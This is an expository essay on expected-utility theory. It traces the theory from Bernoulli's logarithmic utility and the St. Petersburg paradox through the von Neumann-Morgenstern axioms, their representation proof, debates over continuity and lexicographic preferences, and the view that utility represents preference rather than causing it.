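# The expected-utility axioms: what they assume, what utility measures, and whether preferences can be revised

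## What does expected-utility theory say about a decision-maker?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice for an agent who is uncertain what each option will lead to. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. The agent is usually a person, but the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) includes any entity capable of deliberation and action.

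### From money to utility

Suppose someone must choose between 9,000 ducats for certain and a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket's expected money value is ½ × 20,000 + ½ × 0 = 10,000 ducats. Early writers on probability thought the ticket was worth this average to anyone who held it. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli disagreed in a Latin paper of 1738, which Louise Sommer translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He thought that a very poor man with the ticket could sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. If both are right, the ticket's value differs from person to person.

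Bernoulli's other example came from his cousin Nicolaus, who had put an early version of it to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and twice as much for each further toss. The first toss contributes ½ × 1 = ½ ducat to Paul's expectation, the second ¼ × 2 = ½, the third ⅛ × 4 = ½, and every later toss another half. The sum is infinite, yet Nicolaus observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell Paul's place in the game for twenty ducats. The puzzle is now called the St. Petersburg paradox, after the St. Petersburg academy's journal, which published Daniel's paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

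Bernoulli kept the averaging but applied it to something other than money. He assumed that a small gain brings a person utility in inverse proportion to the wealth that the person already has. If w is wealth and u is utility, then du = b·dw/w for some positive constant b, and so utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. A gamble is worth whatever sure gain would raise the person's utility by the same amount. For a man who owns 100 ducats, the ticket is worth √(100 × 20,100) − 100, or about 1,318 ducats, so he should jump at an offer of 9,000. For a man who owns 100,000 ducats the same formula yields about 9,545, and he does well to buy. In the coin game, Paul's place is worth two ducats to a man with nothing, about four to a man with a hundred ducats and about six to a man with a thousand. (The result depends on the prizes. If they grew so fast that their logarithms doubled with each toss,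 the expected utility would be infinite too.)

The same logarithmic rule explains insurance. Bernoulli imagined a Petersburg merchant whose cargo, in Amsterdam, will sell for 10,000 rubles if it arrives. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but the insurer asks for 800. By Bernoulli's rule, the merchant should pay if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer can sensibly offer the contract if he owns more than about 14,243. If both conditions hold, the contract raises each man's expected utility, even though the merchant loses 300 rubles on average.

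The logarithm was still a guess about people in general. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had written to Nicolaus in 1728 with a similar theory but different curves. In one, prizes above 2²⁴ ducats are worth no more than 2²⁴ ducats, which makes the coin game worth 13 ducats. In the other, satisfaction grows as the square root of money, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats. Bernoulli allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom and so values that sum more than a poorer man would. Neither man had a way to find out which curve fit a given person.

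### The ordinalist objection

Nineteenth-century utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick understood utility as an amount of pleasure or happiness. At the start of the twentieth century, economists known as ordinalists began to doubt that anyone could measure such an amount. Their argument relies on a few terms that decision theorists still use.

An outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about in one way things could turn out. "A cup of coffee" is not a complete outcome, because most people would rank coffee above beer at breakfast but below it on a hot afternoon. The description must also include the time, the weather and anything else that matters to the drinker. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economist's model of choice, Amy wonders whether to approach a lost dog.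 She thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that she will return it to its owner, 0.3 that it will run off and 0.1 that it will bite her and then run off. For her, approaching the dog is a lottery over three outcomes. A certain outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

The preference relation is the agent's ranking of these options. The notation p ≽ q means that the agent ranks p at least as high as q, p ≻ q means that she ranks p strictly higher, and p ~ q means that she is indifferent between them.

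Ordinalists such as the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto accepted that people have preferences and that their choices are evidence of them. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they denied that choices reveal anything more than a ranking. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent their ranking correctly, but so do 100, 0 and −8. These utilities are on an ordinal scale, which means that only their order carries information. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other two numbers in the same order would do.

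If utility is only ordinal, the advice to maximise expected utility does not determine what to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then being dry with one, then being wet. Both sets of utilities below respect that order.

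| Option | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella, first set | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home, first set | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Take the umbrella, second set | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it at home, second set | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

She should take the umbrella on the first set and leave it on the second. An ordinalist has no grounds for preferring either set, so cannot advise her whether to take it.

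Economists mostly sided with the ordinalists. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), they rebuilt their subject on preferences alone in the 1930s and 1940s and seemed to have permanently abandoned the idea of utility as a quantity, but it returned almost immediately.

### A scale from gambles

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had found a way around the objection in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles, rather than the choices between guaranteed outcomes that the ordinalists had looked at. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

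Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her ranking does not settle whether Bangkok is nearly as good for her as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the probability of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If this happens at ¾, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the lottery has expected utility ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, so Bangkok also has utility ¾. If she were instead indifferent at a probability of 1/10, Bangkok would have utility 1/10, close to that of Amsterdam.

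With a small change, the same method can assign utilities to outcomes outside the original pair. We assign tea utility 1 and coffee utility 0 for our drinker, and call the utility of milk, which she ranks last, m. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and an even chance of tea or milk, then ½ × 1 + ½ × m = 0, so m is −1. If she will give up her coffee only when the chance of tea rather than milk is at least ⅞, then m is −7. An ordinalist who sees only her choices among drinks would find −1 and −7 equally good descriptions of her, but her choices among gambles show which value is right.

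Utility is measured on an interval scale, as temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The zero and the unit are conventions, but once they are fixed, so is every other number. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice the first. But a gap of ten Celsius degrees is always a gap of eighteen Fahrenheit degrees. Similarly, replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is greater than 0 (a positive affine transformation), changes every lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b. This preserves the ranking of the lotteries, which is all that expected-utility theory needs.

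An interval scale has no natural zero, so Bangkok has no absolute utility. The scale also doesn't allow comparisons of utility between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that two travellers may share the same ranking and the same ¾, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

The method finds an agent's utilities by assuming that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as applying the principle "backwards", because one usually reasons from desires to the best choice, and here one reasons from choices to desires. The method may look circular, but measuring any quantity that cannot be seen directly requires assuming some link between it and things that can, as a thermometer-maker assumes that mercury expands with heat. The assumption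 about the agent can be false, because some patterns of preference fit no assignment of utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy for the method to succeed. These conditions are the axioms of expected-utility theory, and the 1947 second edition of their book has an appendix on them.

### Where the probabilities come from

In the holiday example, the agent knew the probability of winning Cardiff. Economists speak of risk when an agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when she does not know the probabilities, or perhaps even the possible outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with risk. They took the probabilities as given and treated them as objective chances, like those of a fair coin or a roulette wheel.

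Most decisions don't come with known chances, and Ramsey had taken on the harder task of finding an agent's degrees of belief and her utilities together. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the agent in itself, such as whether a coin lands heads. If she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but doesn't mind whether she gets Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails or the other way round, then she believes in heads to degree ½. We can use that coin to find an outcome she ranks halfway between two others, then keep halving the intervals to build a scale of utilities without assuming any chances. Degrees of belief come last, in the order that *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* sets out. Suppose Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, ¾ and 1, and she is indifferent between getting Bangkok for certain and getting Cardiff if it rains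 tomorrow but Amsterdam if it doesn't. If she doesn't care about the rain for its own sake, her degree of belief in rain must be ¾.

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave this approach its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. On Savage's view, the difference between risk and uncertainty loses most of its importance because a rational agent always has degrees of belief to calculate with. Some critics reply that real ignorance differs from having a probability in mind and calls for different principles of choice.

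### Prescribing, predicting and interpreting

People put the theory to three uses, and evidence that matters a great deal for one may matter little for another.

Philosophers mostly use expected-utility theory to prescribe what a decision-maker ought to do. The walker who uses the first set of utilities ought to take her umbrella. This advice depends on what she cares about and believes. The theory requires her attitudes to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't require them to be good. For example, someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries ought to prefer cherries to strawberries, but need not like cherries.

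Economists have more often used the theory to describe or predict what people do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that it does this poorly in many situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility notes that such failures do not settle how people should choose. People also make mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody revises arithmetic because of them. The comparison helps defend the theory only if people who depart from it are making mistakes, and some of the best-known departures look reasonable even after long reflection.

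We can also use the theory to infer what an agent believes and wants from her behaviour. We already do this roughly in everyday life. If I get out of bed although I would like to stay, my sense of duty was presumably the stronger motive. With the theory, we can make this inference exact, but only by assuming a good deal. Suppose that Amy leaves the lost dog alone. Give its return to the owner a utility of 1, and give a utility of 0 both to its running off and to her never having approached it. If her probabilities are the ones above, she must think a bite more than six times as bad as the return is good, since only then does 0.6 − 0.1 × (badness of a bite) fall below 0. But perhaps she minds bites much less and simply thinks this dog likely to bite. Her one choice is consistent with both explanations, and an interpreter needs many more choices, or some independent knowledge of her beliefs,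 to decide between them. People can also disagree about what kind of fact such an interpretation describes. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated them as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximise expected utility.

Each of these uses depends on the axioms, and philosophers and economists disagree about how much the axioms can justify. Does rationality require an agent's preferences to satisfy them? If the preferences do satisfy them, does the resulting number measure the strength of a desire or an amount of good, or does it only represent the agent's ranking? Since the theory starts from preferences, where do they come from, and could an agent ever have reason to change them?

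## What are the axioms, and how do they produce a utility function?

The axioms of expected-utility theory are conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries, and none of them involves utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery whose numbers have the higher expected value. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

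Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms confused many of their first readers. The two men treated all the lotteries that an agent ranks equally as a single object, but did not make this clear until their second edition. According to Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988), clearing up the misunderstandings took about a decade and help from several other writers. Fishburn used a more compact set of axioms from Niels Erik Jensen's *An Introduction to Bernoullian Utility Theory* (1967).

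### The four axioms

The axioms concern mixtures of lotteries. The mixture αp + (1−α)q is itself a lottery, which gives the agent lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. In an example from Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), p pays $100 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.7, while q pays $100 or $300 with equal probability. The mixture 0.1p + 0.9q pays $100 with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48, $200 with probability 0.07 and $300 with probability 0.45.

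We assume that the agent ranks every lottery we can form by mixing the outcomes, including lotteries that nobody will ever offer her. Her attitude to one such lottery, the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, fixed the utility of Bangkok.

For all lotteries p, q and r, the axioms are:

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p. (If both hold, the agent is indifferent.)
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
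- Independence: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ q for some α strictly between 0 and 1, and q ≻ βp + (1−β)r for some β strictly between 0 and 1.

Jensen's list has only three axioms because he combines completeness and transitivity into one axiom about strict preference. This axiom requires that if an agent prefers lottery p to lottery r, she doesn't also prefer r to p, and any other lottery q is worse than p or better than r.

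An agent with complete preferences can compare any two options, however different. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. If her preferences are also transitive, she can put the options in a single order, possibly with ties but without cycles or gaps. For a finite set of options, this order is enough to define an ordinal utility function. The remaining axioms are about probability.

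To see the point of independence, imagine a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. You must choose between two tickets. Both pay r on tails. On heads, one pays p and the other pays q. If you prefer p to q, it seems you should choose the ticket that pays p on heads, because your choice makes no difference on tails. But the French economist Maurice Allais found pairs of choices that violate independence and many people think reasonable.

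Independence can also help someone who can't decide. Fishburn describes a person who has no clear preference between these two lotteries:

| Prize | Probability in lottery R | Probability in lottery S |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| $80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.02 |

Both lotteries give a 90% chance of the same gamble, which pays either $80 or $100 with equal probability. The remaining 10% of R is a sure $50. The remaining 10% of S is a gamble with an 80% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing. If she knows she would rather have this last gamble than a sure $50, then by independence she should prefer S to R.

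This argument treats S as the same lottery whether she plays it in one stage or two. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states this assumption as a further axiom, Reduction of Compound Lotteries, under which an agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Jensen's version needs no separate axiom because a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and both ways of playing S have the same distribution. The assumption still excludes some preferences, since someone might enjoy the suspense of a two-stage draw, as Fishburn notes, and for her the two ways of playing are not equally good.

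Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. Our traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Continuity requires some chance of Cardiff, short of certainty, at which she would give up Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. It also requires some chance of Cardiff, above zero, at which she would keep Bangkok.

### From the axioms to a utility function

The theorem can now be stated exactly. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function U that assigns a number to every lottery and has two properties. It respects her ranking, so that U(p) > U(q) exactly when p ≻ q. It is also linear, which means that

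U(αp + (1−α)q) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q).

The utility of a mixture is therefore the same mixture of the utilities, and the expected-utility formula follows from this rule. A lottery over three outcomes is a mixture of one outcome with a lottery over the other two, so applying the rule twice gives the lottery's utility as the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Longer lotteries require more applications. Bernoulli had assumed that people should average utilities in this way, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from conditions on preference.

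For the proof, suppose someone wants to go to a concert. Outcome A is a seat near the stage, B is a seat at the back, and C is no ticket. She prefers A to B and B to C.

We first show that a greater chance of the better prize is always better. If she prefers A to C, she must also prefer an 80% chance of A to a 60% chance, where she gets C otherwise. By independence, the 80% lottery is better than C for certain, because it replaces an 80% chance of C with an 80% chance of A. The 60% lottery is equivalent to a ¾ chance of the 80% lottery and a ¼ chance of C, since ¾ × 80% = 60%. It therefore replaces a quarter of the 80% lottery with C, which is worse, so by independence it is worse than the 80% lottery. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

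Next, we look for a mixture of A and C that she ranks equally with B. The mixture is better than B when the chance of A is 1 and worse when it is 0. Since raising the chance always improves the mixture, there must be a dividing point above which every mixture is better than B and below which every mixture is worse.

The mixture exactly at the dividing point is neither better nor worse than B. If it were better, then by continuity we could mix in a little more C and still have something better than B, even though the chance of A would now be below the dividing point, which is a contradiction. If it were worse, we could mix in a little more A and reach the opposite contradiction. By completeness, then, she is indifferent between B and this mixture. She isn't indifferent between B and any other mixture, because mixtures with different chances of A are never equally good.

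Real people's preferences are rarely as precise as the axioms require. Fishburn gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $35 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and also between that gamble and $36, but who certainly prefers $36 to $35. The axioms rule out this pattern because they make indifference transitive.

Suppose our concert-goer's dividing point is 0.7, so B ~ 0.7A + 0.3C. As with Bangkok, we define an option's utility as the chance of A in its matching mixture. So u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0, where u is the utility of getting an outcome for certain. Options with higher utilities are better, because their matching mixtures have a greater chance of A.

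We still need to show that these numbers are linear. Suppose a lottery p matches a 70% chance of A, a lottery q matches a 20% chance, and a gamble gives an even chance of p or q. We can replace p and then q with their matching mixtures without making the gamble any better or worse. The result is a compound lottery whose total chance of A is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.45, so the gamble's utility is 0.45, halfway between the utilities of p and q. If the chance of p is α instead, the total chance of A is αU(p) + (1−α)U(q), as linearity requires.

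The replacements in this step depend on a version of independence for indifference: if p ~ q, then αp + (1−α)r ~ αq + (1−α)r. Jensen's axiom covers only strict preference, but Fishburn derives the version for indifference from the axioms taken together.

The proof so far assumes that A is the best outcome and C the worst. If there is no best or worst outcome, we can choose any two outcomes to have utilities 1 and 0, then repeat the construction on wider and wider ranges that include both. Fishburn shows that any two such ranges give the same utility to every lottery they share. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, any constant function represents her preferences.)

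It is easier to prove the converse, that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They satisfy independence because mixing p and q with the same r multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α, which leaves its sign unchanged. They satisfy continuity because a small enough change in the probabilities makes only a small change in an average of finite numbers.

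### Using the numbers and changing the scale

Suppose our concert-goer can choose between a gamble with an even chance of A or C and one with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The second has expected utility 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42. She should take the first gamble.

We could have reached this answer without utilities. She is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A, so a 60% chance of B is as good to her as a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of A, which is worse than a 50% chance of A. The expected-utility calculation is shorthand for this argument and saves a lot of work when there are many outcomes.

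The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in the holiday example. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, the outcomes A, B and C have utilities 30, 27 and 20.

| Option | Expected utility, original scale | Expected utility, new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 25 |
| 60% chance of B, otherwise C | 0.42 | 24.2 |

The even chance still wins. Its lead has grown from 0.08 to 0.8, which is the same lead in smaller units.

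Changes of this kind, the positive affine transformations, are the only ones that keep utility linear and preserve the ranking. Suppose that v is another linear function that represents her preferences. Since B is as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, v(B) must lie 70% of the way from v(C) to v(A). The same reasoning applies to every other option. So v(A) and v(C) determine all the other values, and v = au + b, where a is v(A) − v(C) and b is v(C).

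The restriction to linear functions matters. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery would keep the ranking the same, because a larger number has a larger cube. But the even chance of A or C would then have the value 0.5³ = 0.125, which is not the average of 1 and 0. Fishburn points out that many functions like this rank lotteries correctly without being expected utilities. So the theorem establishes that an expected-utility representation of her preferences exists, and that its scale is fixed apart from the zero and the unit, but not that it is the only way to represent them.

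### What linearity looks like

When there are only three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the chance of C, and the vertical axis shows the chance of A. The chance of B is the remainder. A sure B is at the origin, a sure C is at the right-hand corner and a sure A is at the top. An indifference line joins the points that the agent ranks equally.

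For an expected-utility maximiser, these lines are straight and parallel. Our concert-goer will trade 10 percentage points of her chance of B for 7 points of A and 3 of C, since she loses 0.10 × 0.7 and gains 0.07 × 1. This rate of exchange is the same wherever she starts, so every indifference line rises 7 units for every 3 it moves to the right. In general, the slope is (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(B)). The lines are steeper for someone who thinks B almost as good as A, because she gains less by getting A instead of B and so needs a greater chance of A to make up for any risk of C.

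Independence makes the indifference lines in this picture straight and parallel. They are straight because a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either of them. They are parallel because mixing both ends of an indifference line with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, moves each end the same fraction of the way towards that lottery's point. The segment between them gets shorter but keeps its direction, and by independence its ends are still equally good.

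Expected utility is linear in probabilities, but it need not be linear in money. Fishburn describes the owner of a small construction firm who is bidding for a job. Work is so scarce that he would accept a loss of up to $10,000 to get it. We assign a utility of 0 to both a $10,000 loss and not getting the job, and a utility of 1 to a $100,000 profit. He is indifferent between a sure profit of $10,000 and an even chance of the $100,000 profit or the $10,000 loss, so a $10,000 profit has utility 0.5. He is also indifferent between a sure profit of $50,000 and an 80% chance of the $100,000 profit with a 20% chance of the loss, so a $50,000 profit has utility 0.8.

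Economists would call the owner risk-averse because he would exchange his even gamble, which has an average payoff of $45,000, for a sure $10,000. His utility rises by 0.5 between a $10,000 loss and a $10,000 profit, but it takes another $90,000 to raise it by 0.5 again. But doubling his chance of winning the job doubles the expected utility of any bid that would earn him more than his minimum, because losing the job has utility 0. A higher bid would earn more profit but is less likely to win. Fishburn multiplies the chance of winning by the utility of the profit and finds that the owner's best bid is about $206,000.

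The theory also allows the opposite attitude to risk. One person may prefer a 70% chance of losing $6,000 to a sure loss of $4,000, even though the gamble loses $4,200 on average, while another may prefer the sure loss. The axioms require each person's choices to be consistent with one another, but they don't determine the shape of each person's utility function for money.

### Mixture sets and infinite lotteries

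The proof uses very little about probability apart from the rules for combining mixtures. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility* (1953), the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor dropped lotteries altogether and worked with what they called a mixture set. This is any collection of objects with a mixing operation that obeys the following rules:

- 1p + 0q = p
- αp + (1−α)q = (1−α)q + αp
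- α[βp + (1−β)q] + (1−α)q = αβp + (1−αβ)q

The last rule is the reduction of compound lotteries in algebraic form. If you have a chance α of receiving a ticket that gives you p with probability β, and you receive q in all other cases, your total chance of p is αβ.

Herstein and Milnor also used an independence axiom that looks weaker because it covers only indifference and even mixtures: if p ~ q, then ½p + ½r ~ ½q + ½r. In exchange, they needed a stronger continuity axiom. If every mixture in a sequence of mixtures of p and r is at least as good as q, and the proportions approach a limit, then the mixture at that limit must also be at least as good as q. The same applies to mixtures that are never better than q. Fishburn shows that these axioms are jointly equivalent to Jensen's. An argument against one version of independence may therefore not apply to another, so a critic has to consider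 the whole set of axioms.

The expected-utility formula requires further assumptions when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes, as in the St. Petersburg game. Suppose a lottery yields outcomes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Its expected utility is infinite. But if the agent's ranking includes this lottery and satisfies the axioms, U assigns it a finite number, which can't be its expected utility.

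Fishburn avoids the mismatch by adding a dominance axiom: a lottery cannot be worse than q if all its outcomes are better than q, or better than q if all its outcomes are worse. If the agent also ranks mixtures of infinitely many lotteries, her utilities must have an upper and a lower limit. Otherwise someone could construct a lottery so good that any chance of it, however small, would beat any sure outcome, which would violate continuity. Cramer's curve with a ceiling at 2²⁴ ducats has an upper limit, but Bernoulli's logarithm does not, so it can't be the utility function of an agent who satisfies these axioms and could receive any amount of money.

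### Is anything too bad to risk?

Continuity also applies to ordinary gambles with a terrible outcome. Fishburn imagines that you can either take $1 for certain or have a newly minted penny tossed n times. If every toss lands heads, you will be executed. Otherwise, you will receive $2. Since you prefer $2 to $1, and $1 to being executed, continuity implies that you would choose the gamble for some number of tosses. With 100 tosses of a fair penny, the chance of execution is less than 1 in 10³⁰. If you would take the $1 no matter how many tosses there were, your preferences violate the axiom.

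The standard reply is that people accept small risks of death for small rewards every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that the many people who think no chance of gaining $10 could justify any risk to their lives would probably still cross a street to retrieve $10 they had dropped, even though a car might kill them.

The reply is good evidence that continuity fits how people behave, but weaker evidence that rationality requires it. A person may cross the street without thinking about the risk and, when someone points it out, may decide that the money wasn't worth it. We would then have to explain what is wrong with her new preference, and her earlier behavior doesn't explain that.

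Some challenges to continuity involve money rather than death. Fishburn considers a choice between $10,000,000 for certain and a coin game that pays $10,000,020 if a head appears before the nth toss and nothing otherwise. Someone might choose the certain sum no matter how large n is. She may see no reason to risk $10,000,000, however slightly, for another $20, even if she doesn't think going without the money is infinitely bad.

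An infinitely good outcome would also violate the axiom. In Pascal's wager, eternal life with God has infinite value, so it is worth wagering on God if there is any chance that he exists. Any chance of eternal life, however small, is then better than an ordinary good. We can't represent this attitude just by giving eternal life infinite utility, because a 1% chance of it and a 99% chance would both have infinite expected utility, and a believer would surely prefer the 99% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility lists several alternatives, including number systems with different sizes of infinity and utilities with more than one component.

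In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out a version of utility with several components. He dropped continuity and kept completeness, transitivity and independence. Without continuity he could no longer derive the version of independence for indifference, so he added it as an axiom. An agent who satisfies his axioms has a list of utilities for each lottery instead of a single number. Her preferences are called lexicographic because she compares the lists as we order words in a dictionary, by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on.

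For example, let the first entry be the agent's chance of survival and the second her expected winnings in dollars. The sure dollar has the list (1, 1). The gamble with 100 tosses has a first entry very slightly below 1 and a second entry very slightly below 2. She takes the sure dollar because its first entry is higher, and adding more tosses would never change this. No mixture of $2 and execution is as good to her as $1 without being better. If the mixture contains any chance of execution, it is worse than $1, and if it contains none, it is just $2, which is better. So the step of the proof that found an equally good mixture for every middling option fails.

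Each entry in the list is still an expected value, so dropping continuity leaves much of the theory intact. This is one reason decision theorists have worried less about continuity than about the other axioms. Fishburn thinks the axiom owes more to the use of real numbers as utilities than to intuitions about what is rational. As of 1988, he had also found almost no experimental evidence that people violate it.

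Lexicographic preferences have a serious drawback, however, because any difference in the first entry, no matter how tiny, outweighs every difference in the second. An agent who puts survival first would give up her life savings to reduce her risk of death by one in a trillion. Real options almost never carry exactly the same risk of death, so her interest in money would almost never affect what she does. Moral prohibitions raise the same difficulty. If avoiding the death of an innocent person takes absolute priority, it is hard to say what anyone may do, since very many acts have a small chance of killing someone.

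Some philosophers nevertheless defend lexicographic utility for catastrophes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches (2021) and Daniel Steel and Bartha (2023) defend it as a formal version of the precautionary principle, which says that policymakers should err on the side of caution when a disaster is possible. H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2024 that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025.

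Ignoring very small differences in risk would reduce this sensitivity, but it would violate transitivity. Suppose the agent treats two chances of death as equal if they differ by less than one in a million, and then chooses whichever option pays more. She will prefer an extra dollar with a slightly higher risk to her present position, and another dollar with another slight increase to that. After enough steps the risk is large, and she prefers her original position to the one she has reached, even though she preferred every step to the one before it.

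## Why is utility an indicator of preference and not something the agent chooses?

Our concert-goer prefers an even chance of a front seat to a 60% chance of a back seat. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.42, but comparing them only restates her preferences as arithmetic, without explaining them. We gave the back seat a utility of 0.7 because she ranked it equally with a 70% chance of a front seat. If she satisfies the axioms, that ranking already commits her to preferring the even chance.

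### Preferences first, numbers second

Fishburn describes many theorems of utility theory as ways of turning an assumed structure of preferences into a matching structure of numbers. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa explained that we assign A a higher utility than B because the agent prefers A to B, and they warned against saying that she prefers A because its utility is higher.

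Von Neumann and Morgenstern caused confusion by reusing the word "utility". To many economists, it still meant the pleasure or satisfaction that the ordinalists had given up trying to measure, so a new way of measuring utility looked like a way of measuring those feelings. The early disputants had missed that the theory starts with preferences over lotteries and derives the utilities of outcomes from them. HET Website's *The Early Debates* lists a decade of papers that tried to sort out the confusion, by Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage, Daniel Ellsberg and others, including William Baumol's *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958).

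The game theorist Ken Binmore (2009), in *Rational Decisions*, calls the mistake the "causal utility fallacy". His warning goes further than Luce and Raiffa's because he works with revealed preference, the view that a preference is a pattern in choices rather than a mental state that causes them. On that view, even "she chose tea because she prefers it" gets the explanation backwards, since her choosing tea is what makes it true that she prefers it. Someone who thinks preferences are mental states that cause choices can accept Luce and Raiffa's point and reject Binmore's.

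Daniel Hausman (2006) more mildly calls the causal reading "questionable" in *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory*. He thinks students adopt it naturally. They learn that the utility of a $100 bet on a fair coin is half of U($100) plus half of U($0), and they take the calculation to explain why the agent wants the bet. Hausman objects that nobody could have assigned the two utilities "unless agents already had preferences over an infinite set of lotteries".

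He allows that the theory might help someone form a preference in a tricky case. Suppose the concert-goer is confident about simple gambles but can't decide between two complicated ones with a dozen outcomes each. She could work out her utilities from the simple gambles, calculate the expected utility of each complicated one, and prefer the one with the higher result. But she trusts the calculation because she endorses the axioms and her simpler preferences, and the utilities only represent what follows from them.

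Preferences can still have ordinary explanations. Pandora, the decision-maker in Binmore's examples, prefers an umbrella to an ice cream when rain threatens because she hopes to stay dry. Saying that the umbrella has a higher utility for her adds nothing to this explanation.

### What "maximising utility" leaves open

Our concert-goer chooses between tickets, and utility is not an extra benefit that comes with them. The description of each outcome includes everything she cares about, but it doesn't include utility. Saying that she maximises expected utility means that her preferences among tickets satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

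So the theory doesn't imply that people are selfish. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man called Marty, who may prefer that Hillary Clinton win the presidency, that Apple's stock double in value, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Only the preference about Apple's stock obviously concerns his own finances. A woman who gives away her savings still maximises expected utility if she ranks gambles over the number of lives she might save in accordance with the axioms. Nor does the theory imply that people pursue pleasure. If a mountaineer prefers a cold and frightening ascent to a pleasant afternoon at home, the ascent has the higher utility for her.

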